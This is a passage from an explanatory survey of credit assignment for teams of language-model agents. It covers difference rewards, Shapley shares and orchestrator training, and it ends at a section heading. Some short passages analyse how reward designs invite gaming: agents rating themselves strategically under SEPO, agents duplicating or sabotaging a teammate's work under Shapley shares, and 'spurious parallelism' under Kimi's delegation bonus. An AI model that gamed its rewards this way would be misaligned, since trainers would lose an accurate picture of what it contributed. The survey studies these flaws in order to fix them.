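Earlier researchers had mostly avoided the average-action version. The average depends on the agent's policy, so the value of this reward changes whenever the policy does, which makes it harder to learn. Foerster and colleagues point out that this doesn't matter for a policy gradient, because the average contributes zero to the expected update. They tested COMA on battles in the game StarCraft, with a separate agent controlling each unit. It did better on average than other actor-critic methods, and its best agents were competitive with central controllers that had information about the whole battlefield.

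A unit in StarCraft has a short list of possible actions, but a language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens can write $10^{500}$ different messages of 100 tokens. Software that computes difference rewards can't compare a message with every alternative, so it has to remove the message, replace it with a fixed one, or sample a few alternatives.

### When later agents have already reacted

The alignment proof holds the other agents' behaviour fixed. That makes sense when all agents act at once, but in a text pipeline the later agents have read what the earlier ones wrote. If the software deletes the Thinker's reasoning but keeps the Solver's answer, the score doesn't change, so the Thinker gets a reward of zero whether its reasoning was good or wrong. The remaining transcript may also not make sense, since the Solver could be citing step 2 of a deleted plan.

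*An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* handles such effects by resetting the agent's action and everything the agent influences. For a Thinker, that includes the Solver's answer. A missing answer scores 0, so the Thinker's reward is again the full team score. The rule is aligned but no less noisy than a shared reward.

Keeping only some of the later messages can be worse. In a pipeline with a Thinker, a Solver and a Checker, a good plan might lead to a score of 1 and a bad one to 0, while the Solver succeeds 60 per cent of the time without a plan. If the software deletes the plan, keeps the Solver's solution and re-runs only the Checker, the score stays at 1 after the good plan and 0 after the bad one, so both plans get zero credit. If it also re-runs the Solver, the good plan gets 0.4 on average and the bad one −0.6. When the software keeps the solution, the subtracted score still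 depends on the plan through that solution, so it is no longer a baseline and subtracting it changes what the Thinker learns.

Methods that add up rewards over time can have the same problem. *Difference Rewards Policy Gradients* (2020) calculates an average-action difference at every time step, using the state the team actually reached, and credits each action with the sum of the differences from that step onward. But each later difference averages zero over the agent's own choices at that step, whatever the agent did earlier, so on average an action gets credit only for its immediate reward. A Thinker that writes once at the start of a pipeline and is scored only at the end would learn nothing from that sum.

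The remedy is to re-run the pipeline from just before the agent acted, with all later agents responding afresh. The re-run does not use the agent's actual message, so its score is a valid baseline and the gradient proof holds. Alignment now holds on average rather than in every run, because the later agents may do better or worse in the re-run by chance.

### CCPO runs the Solver alone

Counterfactual credit policy optimisation (CCPO), the method of Li and colleagues, applies difference rewards to a Thinker and a Solver. For each question, the pair makes several joint attempts, and the Solver makes the same number of attempts without the Thinker. The Thinker's credit for each joint attempt is that attempt's score minus the score of one solo attempt. The Solver can't have a matching reward, because removing the Solver leaves no answer to grade. It trains on a blend of the team and solo scores,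 with more weight on the team score if the Thinker has helped before.

Li and colleagues prove that the Thinker's credit leaves the average gradient unchanged and reduces noise if the solo score is a better baseline than zero. But GRPO's baseline is already better than zero. Suppose the pair answers a question correctly 75 per cent of the time and the Solver alone does so 70 per cent of the time.

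| Number that multiplies the Thinker's update | Mean square |
|---|---|
| Team score | 0.75 |
| Team score minus one solo score | 0.40 |
| Team score minus its average | 0.19 |

Subtracting a solo score works better than subtracting nothing, but it is about twice as noisy as subtracting the average because the solo score also varies by chance.

CCPO also subtracts the group's average credit afterwards, which removes the useful part of the comparison. Suppose all four joint attempts are right, and three of the four solo attempts are right. A shared reward produces no update. Under CCPO, the Thinker's message paired by chance with the failed solo attempt gets an advantage of +1.73, and the other three get −0.58, although the Solver saw none of those messages in its solo attempts. Subtracting the average of all four solo scores would avoid this, but GRPO's own baseline would then cancel that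 average and leave the shared reward. So for the Thinker, this form of counterfactual credit adds noise to GRPO with little benefit.

The test results are mixed. These are the percentages of problems solved by pairs of Qwen2.5-7B models.

| Benchmark | Untrained | Shared reward | CCPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 74.4 | 75.4 | 77.6 |
| AIME25 | 6.7 | 13.3 | 10.0 |
| AMC23 | 55.0 | 57.5 | 45.0 |
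| Gaokao2023 | 57.4 | 57.7 | 59.7 |
| MinervaMath | 25.7 | 24.6 | 26.1 |

Across four base models trained with GRPO, CCPO beat the shared reward in 13 of 18 comparisons, including all four on MATH500, where it scored 1.0 to 2.2 points higher. On AMC23, it scored 12.5 points lower than the shared reward with one model but 10 to 15 points higher with the other three. AMC23 has only 40 problems, so 12.5 points is five problems. Li and colleagues trained each configuration once and did not match compute. CCPO uses more because it also runs and grades the solo attempts. With four attempts per question, it generates twelve messages, compared with eight for the shared reward.

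Some of the gain probably comes from the Solver's reward. When Li and colleagues removed the Thinker from the trained 7-billion-parameter pair, the Solver alone scored 76.0 on MATH500, more than the full pair trained on a shared reward. The Thinker added 1.6 points with the 7-billion-parameter model and 4.6 with the 1.5-billion-parameter model, so the pair does use the Thinker's messages, but this doesn't show that the counterfactual improved them.

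Li and colleagues also tried SEPO, a method that takes less computation, in which the agents grade themselves and each other. A verifier first gives both agents +1 for a right answer or −1 for a wrong one. The software then averages each agent's rating of itself with its partner's rating of it, and calculates that average as a share of the two agents' combined score. An agent with a larger share than in its other attempts at the question gets slightly more credit if the answer was right and slightly more blame if it was wrong. The adjustment is at most 0.2, so a wrong answer can't earn a higher reward than a right one.

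The ratings can dominate training on some questions. If every attempt is right, the attempts differ only in their ratings, and an optimiser that divides by the standard deviation will scale those small differences up to the usual size. An agent gains nothing by always giving itself the highest rating, because the software compares its attempts with one another, but it can gain by rating itself highly when it expects the answer to be right and modestly when it doesn't, which has little to do with who contributed what.

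SEPO's results were about as uneven as CCPO's. A team of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model and a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, trained with the GSPO optimiser, scored 82.5 per cent on AMC23 with SEPO, compared with 80.0 with CCPO and 72.5 with the shared reward. On MinervaMath, SEPO came last of the three, at 25.4 per cent.

### C3 restarts from the same point

A more careful use of re-runs compares several messages that an agent could have written in the same situation. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Trace Is the State*, call their version C3. The software returns to the moment before an agent wrote, samples $n$ alternative messages, and has the rest of the team finish the task $c$ times after each one. The credit for message $j$ is its average score $\hat Q_j$ minus the average for the other messages:

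$$\hat A_j = \hat Q_j - \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{k\neq j}\hat Q_k$$

If four plans lead to average scores of 0.75, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.25, the first plan's credit is 0.75 minus the average of the other three, 0.42, or +0.33. The last plan's credit is −0.33. This is the average-action comparison, computed over a few sampled messages instead of the full list. The sampling method of Zhao and colleagues scores each message immediately and continues only from the best one. C3 instead continues from every message, so a plan's credit depends on what the team does with it.

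Each credit is correct on average if the record of the run, which Chen and colleagues call the trace, contains everything that affects what happens next. This is easy to arrange when agents read only the question and one another's messages. When agents use tools, the software also has to restore the tools' outputs, the agents' memory and any decision about who acts next. Anything truly random can be drawn again, but this adds noise. If a worker has already changed a live database or emailed a customer, replaying the text does not undo the action, and the credits are no longer guaranteed to be correct on average.

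Hidden conditions can even reverse the sign of the credit, as Zhang proves with an abstract example. For a concrete case, suppose an unlogged alarm goes off in half of all runs, a worker always restarts the server when the alarm goes off and only then, and every run succeeds. If the server would have crashed without those restarts, restarting improves success by 50 percentage points on average. If they were unnecessary and a restart in the other runs would have broken something, restarting lowers success by 50 points. The logs are identical in both cases, so telling them apart takes a re-run that restores the server as well as the text.

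Chen and colleagues criticise CCPO's removal of an agent as biased, while Li and colleagues prove that it is unbiased. Both are right because they use "biased" in different senses. Removing the Thinker measures the value of having a Thinker, whereas C3 measures the value of one message compared with others the Thinker might have written. At a given point, the two measures differ by the same amount for every message, so the choice between them doesn't change the messages' order or the average gradient. It does matter when a designer compares credit between agents. In a three-agent pipeline, Chen and colleagues looked at 52 points where the first agent's message made a clear difference to both answer and score. Removing the message lowered the score by 0.02 on average, but at a single point the score typically moved by 0.20, sometimes up and sometimes down.

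They also compared C3 with a learned critic in a pipeline where a Reasoner wrote a plan and an Actor gave the answer. For each question, they ranked four plans by how well the Actor did in 16 fresh runs per plan, then compared C3's and the critic's estimates with that ranking. C3's ranking, based on four runs per plan, had a correlation of 0.69 with it, close to the 0.73 between two separate sets of 16 runs. The critic, trained on the same kind of data that C3 collects, had a correlation of 0.29.

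For training, they compared C3 with MAGRPO, the shared-reward method of Liu and colleagues, and with MAPPO, which uses a critic that sees every agent's input. All three used a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and eight complete runs per question. The table gives accuracy on MATH500 under two limits on message length, and the number of tokens used for training under the longer limit.

| Method | 512-token limit | 2,048-token limit | Training tokens (millions) |
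|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | – | 88.5 | 0 |
| MAPPO | 69.3 | 88.9 | 191.9 |
| MAGRPO | 74.5 | 89.0 | 213.6 |
| C3 | 82.8 | 89.5 | 120.0 |

The short-limit results are averages over five training runs. C3's 8.3-point lead on MATH500 is statistically clear, but its leads on three other benchmarks are not. With longer messages, the MATH500 lead shrinks to half a point, and even the untrained model scores higher than any model did under the short limit. Much of what the models learned faster with C3 may therefore have been how to fit a solution into 512 tokens. Each long-limit result comes from a single trained model, and MAGRPO's figure was measured before its training collapsed and its score fell to 1.9 per cent.

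C3 used fewer tokens because its runs shared plans. For each question, the Reasoner wrote two plans and the Actor wrote four solutions for each plan. This took ten messages, whereas eight separate runs would need sixteen.

### What the extra runs buy

Difference rewards take more compute in longer pipelines. In a line of $K$ agents that each write one message, a re-run without agent $i$ needs $K-i$ new messages, so one re-run for each agent adds $K(K-1)/2$. Two agents need one extra message on top of two, and ten agents need 45 on top of ten. With ten agents, a designer could use the same number of messages for 5.5 times as many ordinary runs with a shared reward, which would cut the variance of the average update by a factor of 5.5. The re-runs are worthwhile only if they improve the update by more than those additional ordinary runs would.

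Chen and colleagues found that C3's noise depends on the number of runs at each decision, not directly on the size of the team. If each message gets $c$ runs, the variance that luck adds to its credit is

$$\frac{\sigma^2 n}{c(n-1)}$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the score after a given message. With four messages, four runs each and an outcome that is a coin toss, the standard deviation is 0.29. That is small enough to identify a message that decides the outcome, but too large to detect a slight improvement.

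Early messages in long pipelines often make little difference to the outcome. Chen and colleagues ranked the first agent's messages twice, using separate halves of the runs, and the correlation between the rankings was 0.64 with two agents, 0.15 with five and 0.01 with ten. In the ten-agent chain, the first agent only restated the problem, so there were almost no differences between its messages to rank. Dividing re-runs equally among the agents in such a pipeline wastes most of the re-runs.

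Removing some of the randomness from a re-run makes it more informative. Surio, Engel and colleagues (2026), in *Same Luck, Different Choice*, trained single agents that answer questions by searching a fixed collection of documents. When they changed one decision and re-ran the rest, they reused the random numbers that had selected the later words. If the change made little difference, the agent usually wrote the same text and got the same score. Compared with using fresh random numbers, this multiplies the variance of the comparison by $1-\rho$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the two outcomes. Credit had the wrong sign 6.9 per cent of the time, compared with 21.7 per cent with fresh random numbers.

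Their experiment also includes the comparison missing from CCPO's. With a 3-billion-parameter model, GRPO averaged 37.4 per cent on seven question sets, and doubling its tokens raised this only to 38.1. Re-runs with fresh random numbers reached 40.3 per cent and re-runs with shared ones 42.7, both with 1.7 times GRPO's tokens. In this setting, better credit assignment improved accuracy far more than extra runs did. It is unclear how much of this improvement would carry over to teams, because removing an agent's message changes the next agent's prompt, and the runs with and without the message may then diverge immediately.

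Another option is to estimate the counterfactual from runs the team has already made. *COSAC* (Deshmukh, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) fits a simple model that predicts the team's score as a sum of one value for each agent's action. To judge an agent's choice, it samples how the later agents might respond to that choice and to its alternatives, then compares the predicted scores. This requires generating more text but no more calls to the grader, which helps when grading means running a long test suite or paying for another model's judgement.

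A sum of values for individual actions can't represent every kind of teamwork. If two agents score only when their choices match, the value of each choice depends on what the other agent does. Deshmukh and colleagues tested a game like this and had to include values for pairs of actions, which raised the share of variation that the model explained from 18 to 64 per cent. The number of such combinations grows quickly with the size of the team. Free text also has to be sorted into a few categories before the model can assign values to it.

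In simulated teams choosing among four actions, Deshmukh and colleagues could calculate the true credit exactly. With sixteen agents, the squared error of COSAC's credit was about half of C3's and a thirtieth of MAGRPO's. But more accurate credit did not always mean faster learning. With the same number of grader calls for every method, C3 learned more slowly than MAGRPO at every team size from two to ten, because it used its calls on re-runs and made fewer updates. MAGRPO did best with two agents, but COSAC overtook it as teams grew. With ten agents, COSAC fell short of the best possible score by 0.102 on a normalised scale, compared with 0.125 for MAGRPO and 0.273 for C3.

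They then trained four small Qwen3 models to answer science questions in turn, each seeing the earlier models' reasoning and answers. The team reward combined individual correctness with agreement on the right answer. The table shows the average reward during training, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Team reward | MAGRPO | C3 | COSAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct agreement only | 0.663 | 0.564 | 0.721 |
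| Half and half | 0.689 | 0.629 | 0.747 |
| Individual correctness only | 0.738 | 0.615 | 0.757 |

COSAC learned fastest with all three rewards, and C3 was slowest. When only individual correctness counted, MAGRPO finished higher than COSAC (0.922 versus 0.903), but the difference was within the margin of error. Deshmukh and colleagues tested the methods on ten questions, chosen because the untrained agents disagreed on them and had room to improve. The test measures how quickly a team learns those questions and doesn't show whether it gets better at science questions in general.

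In a second test, Deshmukh and colleagues trained four agents to plan, write, review and finish short programs. COSAC's average shortfall from a perfect score during training was 61 per cent smaller than MAGRPO's, but most of that difference came from one of the ten tasks. Without that task, the shortfall was 24 per cent smaller. Across all ten tasks, they report four wins, two ties and four losses for COSAC.

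## Shapley shares

A difference reward compares the full team with the team minus one agent. In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule that also considers every smaller team. The rule treats the agents as joining one at a time and credits each with the change in the team's score when it joins. An agent's Shapley share is its average credit over all possible joining orders.

Let $v(S)$ be the score that a subset $S$ of the $n$ agents, called a coalition, would achieve without the rest. For each order $o$, let $B_o$ be the coalition of agents that join before agent $i$, and $B_o^{+}$ the same coalition once agent $i$ has joined. Agent $i$'s share is

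$$\phi_i=\frac{1}{n!}\sum_{o}\Big(v(B_o^{+})-v(B_o)\Big)$$

The bracket is what agent $i$ adds when it joins, and the sum runs over all $n!$ possible orders.

### A planner, a coder and a tester

Suppose three agents write a program, and their score is the percentage of hidden tests that it passes. All the values are invented.

| Agents present | Score |
|---|---|
| Nobody, planner only, tester only, or planner and tester | 0 |
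| Coder only | 30 |
| Planner and coder | 60 |
| Coder and tester | 48 |
| All three | 66 |

A good plan prevents some of the bugs that the tester would catch, so the planner adds 30 points to the coder alone but only 18 to the coder and tester together. The next table lists what each agent adds in each of the six orders.

| Order of joining | Planner | Coder | Tester |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner, coder, tester | 0 | 60 | 6 |
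| Planner, tester, coder | 0 | 66 | 0 |
| Coder, planner, tester | 30 | 30 | 6 |
| Coder, tester, planner | 18 | 30 | 18 |
| Tester, planner, coder | 0 | 66 | 0 |
| Tester, coder, planner | 18 | 48 | 0 |
| **Shapley share (average)** | 11 | 50 | 5 |
| **Difference reward** | 18 | 66 | 6 |

The Shapley shares add up to the team's 66 points, while the difference rewards add up to 90. The coder's difference reward is the whole score because there is no program without the coder. Its Shapley share is smaller because the planner and tester get some credit for the points they produce with the coder.

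Shapley proved that only this rule meets four conditions:

- Efficiency: the shares add up to the team's score.
- Symmetry: two agents that add the same amount to every coalition get equal shares.
- Null player: an agent that adds nothing to any coalition gets nothing.
- Additivity: if the score is the sum of two scores, such as one for correctness and one for speed, an agent's share is the sum of its shares of each.

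Difference rewards meet every Shapley condition except efficiency, which requires the shares to add up to the team's total reward. Shapley shares take more work to compute but also meet this condition, so redundant agents split the credit instead of all getting nothing.

In *Breaking Winner-Takes-All*, Chen, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained a single model to find varied solutions to maths problems. They treated eight attempts at a problem as a team and valued the team for covering different correct lines of reasoning. They chose Shapley shares because difference rewards would give almost nothing to attempts that use the same reasoning, since removing any one of them barely changes the team's value.

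Adding up matters when someone has a fixed sum to divide, but it matters less for training rewards, which have no such limit.

### A fair share can favour the wrong choice

Suppose a coder works with a tester that would score zero on its own. The coder can write a self-contained program with its own checks, or one designed for the tester's tools.

| Coder's choice | Score without tester | Team score | Coder's Shapley share | Coder's difference reward |
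|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-contained program | 60 | 70 | 65 | 70 |
| Program designed for the tester | 30 | 90 | 60 | 90 |

With two agents, the coder's Shapley share is the average of the score it gets alone and the amount it adds to the tester's score. The self-contained program raises the coder's share by 5 points but lowers the team's score by 20, so training on Shapley shares would teach the coder to make the choice that is worse for the team.

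Half of the coder's share depends on how well it does without the tester, even though the tester is always there. In a team of $n$ agents, the full team has a weight of only $1/n$, so with ten agents, nine tenths of the weight falls on smaller teams that never do the job. A difference reward uses only the full team's score and subtracts a score that doesn't depend on the agent's choice, so the choice that is best for the team also earns the agent the most reward. Mixing in the team score also helps, and in this example a weight of just over a fifth on that score is enough.

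Doron-Arad and Mossel (2026), in *It Pays to Brag?*, proved that the problem goes beyond Shapley's formula. They considered a creator whose choice of how to produce a result also affects how much others contributed. Suppose a coder can either build on a colleague's library, producing a program worth 100 points that owes everything to the library, or write its own code, producing a program worth 5. Efficiency and the null-player condition give the coder nothing for the 100-point program and 5 points for the 5-point one.

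No rule that meets efficiency, additivity and the null-player condition can always lead the creator to the best option. For that, credit would have to depend on what the creator could have done instead, but efficiency and additivity together make it depend only on the option the creator chose.

A carelessly calculated difference reward fails in the same way. If the software deletes the coder's contribution from the finished program, the library version still scores 100, so the coder gets zero for that version and 5 for its own code. This breaks the independence condition because the subtracted score depends on the coder's choice. The software should subtract the same default score from both programs' scores. If the team would have scored nothing without the coder, the rewards are 100 for the library version and 5 for the coder's own code.

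Doron-Arad and Mossel also give a rule that works once they drop additivity. It divides the score equally among everyone who could have contributed under any of the options. Each share is the team's score divided by a fixed number, so it rises and falls with that score. If agents prefer less effort, however, they again face the incentive to shirk that Holmstrom found when shares sum to the output.

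One advantage of Shapley shares as incentives is that they can guarantee a stable outcome, in which no agent gains by changing its choice alone. *Potential Games are Necessary to Ensure Pure Nash Equilibria* (2014) studies agents that choose which resources to use and divide the value they create there. If the shares must add up to that value, only Shapley shares and their weighted variants guarantee stability. Rules based on marginal contributions also guarantee it, but their payments don't add up to the value created. A stable outcome can still be a poor one, and *Compensation Design* (2026) shows that Shapley-based payments may have no stable outcome when agents bear private costs and the payer has a fixed budget.

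### Copying and sabotage

In *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?*, Yang, Mallick and colleagues (2025) propose training language model agents on Shapley shares. They argue that an agent can't raise its share by duplicating or sabotaging a teammate's work.

The claim about duplication is wrong, because Shapley shares can reward an agent for repeating another's work. If one agent solves the task and a second does nothing, their shares are 1 and 0. If the second agent also solves it, each gets a half, although the team gains nothing. A difference reward would give the second agent nothing for the duplicate solution.

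Whether sabotage raises an agent's share depends on how the software simulates that agent's absence. Suppose two agents score 1 together and would each score 1 alone, so each has a share of 0.5. One then ruins the other's work, and both the team and the saboteur alone score 0.8. If the damage remains when the software removes the saboteur, the other agent scores 0 alone and the saboteur's share rises to 0.8. Yang and colleagues avoid this by replaying a run only up to the missing agent's first turn and having the remaining agents respond afresh. Removing the saboteur then removes the damage too, so the other agent scores 1 alone and the saboteur's share falls to 0.3.

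### Teams that never ran

Three agents can form 8 coalitions (counting the empty one), ten can form 1,024, and twenty can form more than a million. Instead of testing them all, software can sample random orders in which agents join the team and average what an agent adds in each. The estimate is right on average, but each order takes about one run per agent. Yang and colleagues suggest that a few hundred samples are enough to rank agents reliably. For ten agents, 200 orders would take 2,000 runs, about twice as many as testing every coalition once, so sampling saves runs mainly in larger teams.

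Sampling also adds noise. If ten agents could each do a task alone, only the first to join in each sampled order gets any credit, and each agent's true share is 0.1. An estimate from 100 orders has a standard error of 0.03, so it could come out at 0.05 or 0.15. Agents that succeed only some of the time add more noise.

Many coalitions can't run, because a pipeline without its final agent produces nothing to score. *HiveMind* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives such coalitions a value of zero. Its stock-trading team had three analysts, three agents that turned the analyses into market outlooks, and one trader. A coalition needs the trader and at least one agent of each other kind, so 49 of the 128 possible coalitions can run. The researchers also reused outputs when an agent received the same inputs in several coalitions, which cut model calls from 448 to 73.

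Setting these values to zero favours the final agent. If all 49 working coalitions traded equally well, the trader's share would be 64 per cent and every other agent's 6 per cent, purely because of their places in the pipeline. Xia and colleagues used the shares to pick the weakest agent and rewrite its prompt, without training any weights. Returns rose in all eight comparisons (four stocks in two periods). But the researchers didn't try rewriting a randomly chosen agent's prompt, so it is unclear how much the Shapley shares helped.

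The alternative is to replace a missing agent with a simple stand-in, such as a database agent that always returns an empty table. Yang and colleagues warn that a very weak stand-in makes a specialist look more valuable than it is. A strong one leaves less credit to divide, because the shares add up to the team's score minus the score of a team made entirely of stand-ins. In the earlier example, if three weaker models would pass 40 per cent of the tests, the shares would add up to 26 points instead of 66.

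Exact Shapley shares take little computation when the score has a simple structure. Ai, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *ShapE-GRPO*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model to offer several suggestions in one answer and scored the answer by its best suggestion. If the suggestions rate 5, 4 and 3, a short formula gives them shares of 2.5, 1.5 and 1. On a set of data-science coding problems, the trained model offered a working solution 51.0 per cent of the time, compared with 46.5 per cent for a model trained by giving every suggestion the full score. The method divided credit among suggestions from one model, so the result doesn't show how well it would work for agents that respond to one another.

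*CASI* (2026) avoids re-running search agents. It saves what they retrieved, combines the saved results into coalitions and scores each combination with a frozen copy of the system. Researchers in multi-agent reinforcement learning have also trained critics to predict the coalition values, but *An Axiomatic Framework for Reinforcement Learning in Open Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes learning so many values as notoriously unstable.

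### SHARP

SHARP, the method in *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026), trains language model agents. Its developers, at the ride-hailing company Didi Chuxing and several universities, used one 8-billion-parameter Qwen model as both the planner and the workers that run searches for the planner. Each agent's reward combines the team's score and the agent's own credit, each weighted 0.9, with a score for valid tool use, weighted 0.1.

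SHARP takes its name from Shapley but gives each worker a difference reward, which is the team's score minus the score after the software masks that worker's output. It doesn't average over coalitions. For example, one question asked what percentage of the world's Jews belonged to the largest group in 1931. A worker found the answer, 92 per cent. With that worker's output masked, the planner guessed 85, so the worker earned a full point.

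The software never removes the planner. Instead, it gives the planner a bonus proportional to the average of its workers' positive credits. The bonus grows when the planner can't answer without its workers, and how much harm any worker did doesn't affect it.

The closest comparison is MATPO, which trains a planner and workers on a shared reward. The table gives percentages of correct answers.

| Benchmark | One agent, GRPO | MATPO | SHARP |
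|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue | 45.93 | 47.00 | 50.76 |
| GAIA-text | 27.97 | 31.65 | 33.70 |
| WebWalkerQA | 7.47 | 7.47 | 8.50 |
| FRAMES | 30.20 | 37.10 | 37.29 |
| Average | 27.89 | 30.81 | 32.56 |

SHARP's reported 14 per cent gain over multi-agent systems is an average that includes a comparison with an untrained system. Its relative gain over MATPO is 5.7 per cent. On MuSiQue, its lead amounts to seven or eight of the 200 test questions. Computing the credits raised the time per training batch from 684 to 1,345 seconds, and the developers didn't test whether a shared reward would do as well with twice the training time.

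After training, 12.96 per cent of workers had positive credit and 4.40 per cent had negative credit. About 83 per cent had none. Some of those may have been useless, and others may have found the same evidence as a teammate. Removing one worker at a time can't distinguish these cases, but a true Shapley share could.

Some negative credits also reflect mistakes by the grader. One question asked which party held the governorship of Virginia in 1781, and a worker correctly reported that formal parties did not yet exist. The paper presents this worker as harmful because the planner, without it, gave the expected answer, "Democratic-Republican".

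### Credit for single messages

Yang and colleagues offer a proposal without experiments. After a successful run, they would compute each agent's Shapley share and divide it among the agent's messages. A judge, such as another language model, labels each message +1, 0 or −1 according to whether it furthers or works against the agent's overall contribution. If agent $i$ wrote $k_i$ messages with an average label of $\bar s_i$, message $t$ receives

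$$r_{i,t}=\phi_i\left(\frac{1}{k_i}+\lambda\,(s_{i,t}-\bar s_i)\right)$$

where $\lambda$ sets how much the labels matter. For an agent with a share of 0.6, three messages labelled +1, 0 and −1 would receive 0.35, 0.20 and 0.05 if $\lambda$ is 0.25.

They would treat failed runs differently, because shares of a zero score must add up to zero and, in their view, obscure who was responsible. A judge would search for the first harmful message, and training would teach the model to prefer a better alternative. Later messages that tried to repair the error could still earn credit. Shapley shares can still be informative after a failure, though. If a coder would have succeeded alone but a tester broke the program, their shares are +0.5 and −0.5. If every coalition fails, all the shares are zero and don't help identify who was responsible.

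### Agents that bargain over shares

*Shapley-Coop* (Hua, Chen and colleagues, 2025) prompts self-interested agents to negotiate payments, without training them. Before acting, each agent considers whether its plan helps or harms the others and proposes a payment. Afterwards, the agents estimate their Shapley shares and negotiate again.

In an escape game, one agent has to pull a lever, which loses it 1 point, so that the other can leave and earn 10. Neither can escape alone, so each agent's Shapley share is half the net reward of 9, and the agent that leaves should give the other 5.5. Agents based on DeepSeek-V3 failed without negotiation and cooperated only occasionally with ordinary negotiation. With the full procedure, they cooperated and divided the reward almost equally.

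The published formula for the second negotiation contains an error. For every coalition, it uses what the agent adds to the full team instead of what the agent adds to that coalition, so the average equals the difference reward. In the escape game, each agent would claim all 9 points.

Hua and colleagues also had agents divide the reward for writing software in a simulated company, and compared the shares with a measure based on each role's code, decisions, documents and bug fixes. For one small program, the programmer and the chief technology officer each received 25 per cent of the reward, although their measured contributions were 31 to 47 per cent and 5 to 12 per cent respectively. Most other roles received shares closer to their measured contributions. However, the measure is based on what each agent produced, not what the team would have lost without it, so it can't confirm that the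 agents found their Shapley shares.

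## Credit between an orchestrator and its workers

Shared rewards, difference rewards and Shapley shares all take the list of agents as given, but an orchestrator creates that list. In *AOrchestra* (Ruan, Xu and colleagues, 2026), the orchestrator creates each worker by choosing its instruction, the context it can read, its tools and its model. The orchestrator's only other action is to give the final answer, so it also decides what to keep from the workers' reports. After Ruan and colleagues fine-tuned only the orchestrator on examples of expert runs, the system's success rate on GAIA rose by 11.5 percentage points.

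Ordinary runs make it hard to tell whether delegating was a good decision. Suppose an orchestrator answers easy questions alone and gets 90 per cent of them right. It hands hard questions to workers and gets 50 per cent right, where it would have managed 20 per cent alone. Delegation adds 30 points on the hard questions, yet the runs with workers score 40 points lower than the runs without. GRPO avoids this misleading comparison because it compares attempts at the same question. But if the orchestrator delegates in every attempt, or in none, GRPO can't compare delegating with answering alone. In the survey of orchestration traces, Zhang makes the general point that, without strong assumptions, nobody can work out the value of creating a worker at a given moment unless the orchestrator sometimes chooses not to create one in the same situation.

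### One wrong answer, four explanations

Suppose a user asks which of a city's three hospitals, North, Central or South, had the shortest average emergency wait in 2024. The true figures are 95 minutes for North, 80 for Central and 120 for South. The team answers "North" and scores 0. The mistake could have happened in any of four places.

| Where it went wrong | What happened | What would have fixed it |
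|---|---|---|
| Plan | The orchestrator created workers for North and South only | A worker for Central |
| Instruction | It asked Central's worker for "the average wait" without giving a year, and the worker reported 110 minutes, the figure for 2021 | Naming the year |
| Execution | The instruction named the year, but the worker read the wrong row of a table and reported 110 minutes | A more careful worker |
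| Merging | Every report was right, but the orchestrator overlooked Central's when it wrote the answer | A more careful final step |

The answer and the score are the same in all four cases, so no rule that uses only the score can treat the cases differently. If other attempts succeed, a shared reward discourages every step of the failed one, including the correct steps. These are three searches when the merging failed, and the plan and two searches when the execution failed.

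People reading the full log could tell these cases apart but might still disagree about how to assign the blame. When the instruction left out the year, the run would have succeeded if the worker had asked for it or stated which year its figure covered, or if the orchestrator had noticed that the report gave no date.

Counterfactual re-runs can narrow down the cause. If the orchestrator still answers "North" when the software gives it three correct reports, it is merging them badly. If Central's worker reads the right row in nine out of ten re-runs with the same instruction, the original error was a slip. If it returns the 2021 figure every time, the instruction is the more likely cause. These tests take extra runs, and the first one needs correct reports, which a training set with only questions and final answers does not contain. They also have to restore everything that affected the original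 run, not just its text.

Mo, Li and colleagues (2025) saw two of these problems in the planner and search workers they trained in *Multi-Agent Tool-Integrated Policy Optimization*. In some runs the planner noticed a fault in a worker's report, then dropped its objection and sent the next search in the wrong direction. Mo and colleagues suspect that this merging failure arose because their software presented reports as user messages, which models tend to go along with. They also found that the workers did much better when their prompt repeated the user's original question. Presenting reports differently and repeating the question both change the model's input, which a credit rule can't do.

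### Kimi K2.5 trains only the orchestrator

Moonshot's technical report, *Kimi K2.5* (2026), describes a way to avoid dividing credit between the orchestrator and its workers. The workers are earlier checkpoints of the model, which the developers never update. Training treats a worker's report like a search result, as text that the orchestrator reads but did not write, so the update covers only the orchestrator's own tokens.

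According to the report, the workers are frozen because training them together with the orchestrator is unstable and because the final score does not show which workers did well. The orchestrator trains with small workers first and larger ones later to save computation.

The training tasks are ones that a single agent struggles to finish within its limit on steps, such as searching many sources, reading very long documents or downloading large numbers of files. The prompts never tell the orchestrator to delegate. Its reward has three terms:

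$$r = \lambda_1\, r_{\text{parallel}} + \lambda_2\, r_{\text{finish}} + r_{\text{perf}}$$

$r_{\text{perf}}$ scores the result. $r_{\text{parallel}}$ rewards the orchestrator for creating workers. It counters what the report calls serial collapse, in which the orchestrator does everything itself and so never learns whether delegation helps. $r_{\text{finish}}$ is the share of subtasks that the workers complete. It counters "spurious parallelism", in which the orchestrator earns the reward for creating workers without meaningfully dividing the task. The weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ shrink to zero during training, so by the end the orchestrator is rewarded only for the result.

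Moonshot also limits the length of a run, and it counts critical steps instead of total steps:

$$\text{CriticalSteps}=\sum_t\Big(S_{\text{main}}^{(t)}+\max_i S_{\text{sub},i}^{(t)}\Big)$$

In each stage $t$, the orchestrator takes $S_{\text{main}}^{(t)}$ steps, usually one, and worker $i$ takes $S_{\text{sub},i}^{(t)}$. Workers in the same stage run at the same time, so the stage's critical steps are the orchestrator's steps plus those of the slowest worker. If the orchestrator takes one step and three workers take 12, 8 and 10, the stage has 13 critical steps. If the orchestrator instead divides the same 30 worker steps into 26, 2 and 2, the stage has 27. The limit therefore favors dividing the work evenly.

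Accuracy and the amount of parallel work both rose during training. On searches for long lists of items, the swarm reached an F1 score of 79.0 per cent, compared with 72.8 for a single agent, and was up to 4.5 times faster. (F1 combines the share of required items found with the share of found items that were right.) According to Kimi's launch post, the swarm cut running time by 80 per cent in internal evaluations. These figures compare a swarm with one agent, so they show that the trained orchestrator makes good use of workers, but not which parts of the reward it needed. Zhang notes that Moonshot has not disclosed the schedule for the weights or enough comparisons for others to reproduce the method.

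### Padding a run with workers

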